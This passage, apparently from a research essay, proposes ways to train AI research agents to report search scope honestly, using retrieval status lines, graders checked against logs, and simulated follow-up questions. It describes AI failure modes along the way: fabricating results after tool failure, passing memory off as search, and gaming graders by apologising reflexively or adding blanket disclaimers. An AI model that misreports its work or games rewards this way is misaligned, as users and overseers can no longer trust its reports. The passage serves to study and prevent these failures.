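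| Give scope and gaps unasked | "I stopped with 140 results unopened" | A required status line worked as an instruction; making it a trained habit is a proposal |
| Correct a false claim when challenged | "No, I saw only the abstract of that study" | Proposal |
| Avoid blanket disclaimers | A named gap in place of "some studies may be missing" | Ghosh's graders refuse to pay for hedged reports; the effect on training is untested |

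In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, an added instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering made agents more honest. The model chose the right status more than 99% of the time, and the instruction worked unchanged in three other agent systems. A survey needs a more detailed status line, because the model may receive a paper in full, in part or not at all. The harness could fill in the number of papers in each category, and training could then teach the model not to contradict those numbers in the rest of the report.

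Separating recall from search is harder when one answer contains both. A log can show that no search took place, but not whether a particular sentence came from memory. A workable rule would be to treat a factual sentence as background knowledge unless a passage in the log supports it, and to reward the model for labelling it that way. This would sometimes mislabel a sentence that came from a search, but that is a smaller error than presenting something from memory as if it had been found by searching.

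Training a model to correct itself requires follow-up questions. A simulated user could ask, "Did you read all 80 papers?", and the grader could compare the reply with the log. Many of the claims the user questions should be true, because if they were all false, the model could earn full marks by apologising every time. It would then falsely retract an accurate report whenever a user questioned it.

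Blanket disclaimers have much the same problem. A warning that the search may have missed something is nearly always true, so a model rewarded for any admission will add that warning to every answer, and readers will soon ignore it. The grader should reward a model only for admitting specific gaps that the log confirms. It should also penalise false admissions, such as claiming to have read only abstracts when the model received the full papers. A model that answers a simple question from memory and does not claim to have surveyed the evidence can keep its statement of scope to a few words.

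A reward based on the log can't teach a model when to say that it found everything, because the log doesn't contain the studies it missed. To teach this, developers could train the model on fixed collections in which they already know every relevant document, like the ones researchers use to measure recall. The model would estimate what share of the relevant documents it had found, and the grader would score the estimate against the true share. On the open web, where nobody knows the true share, the model should describe its search without claiming to have found everything.
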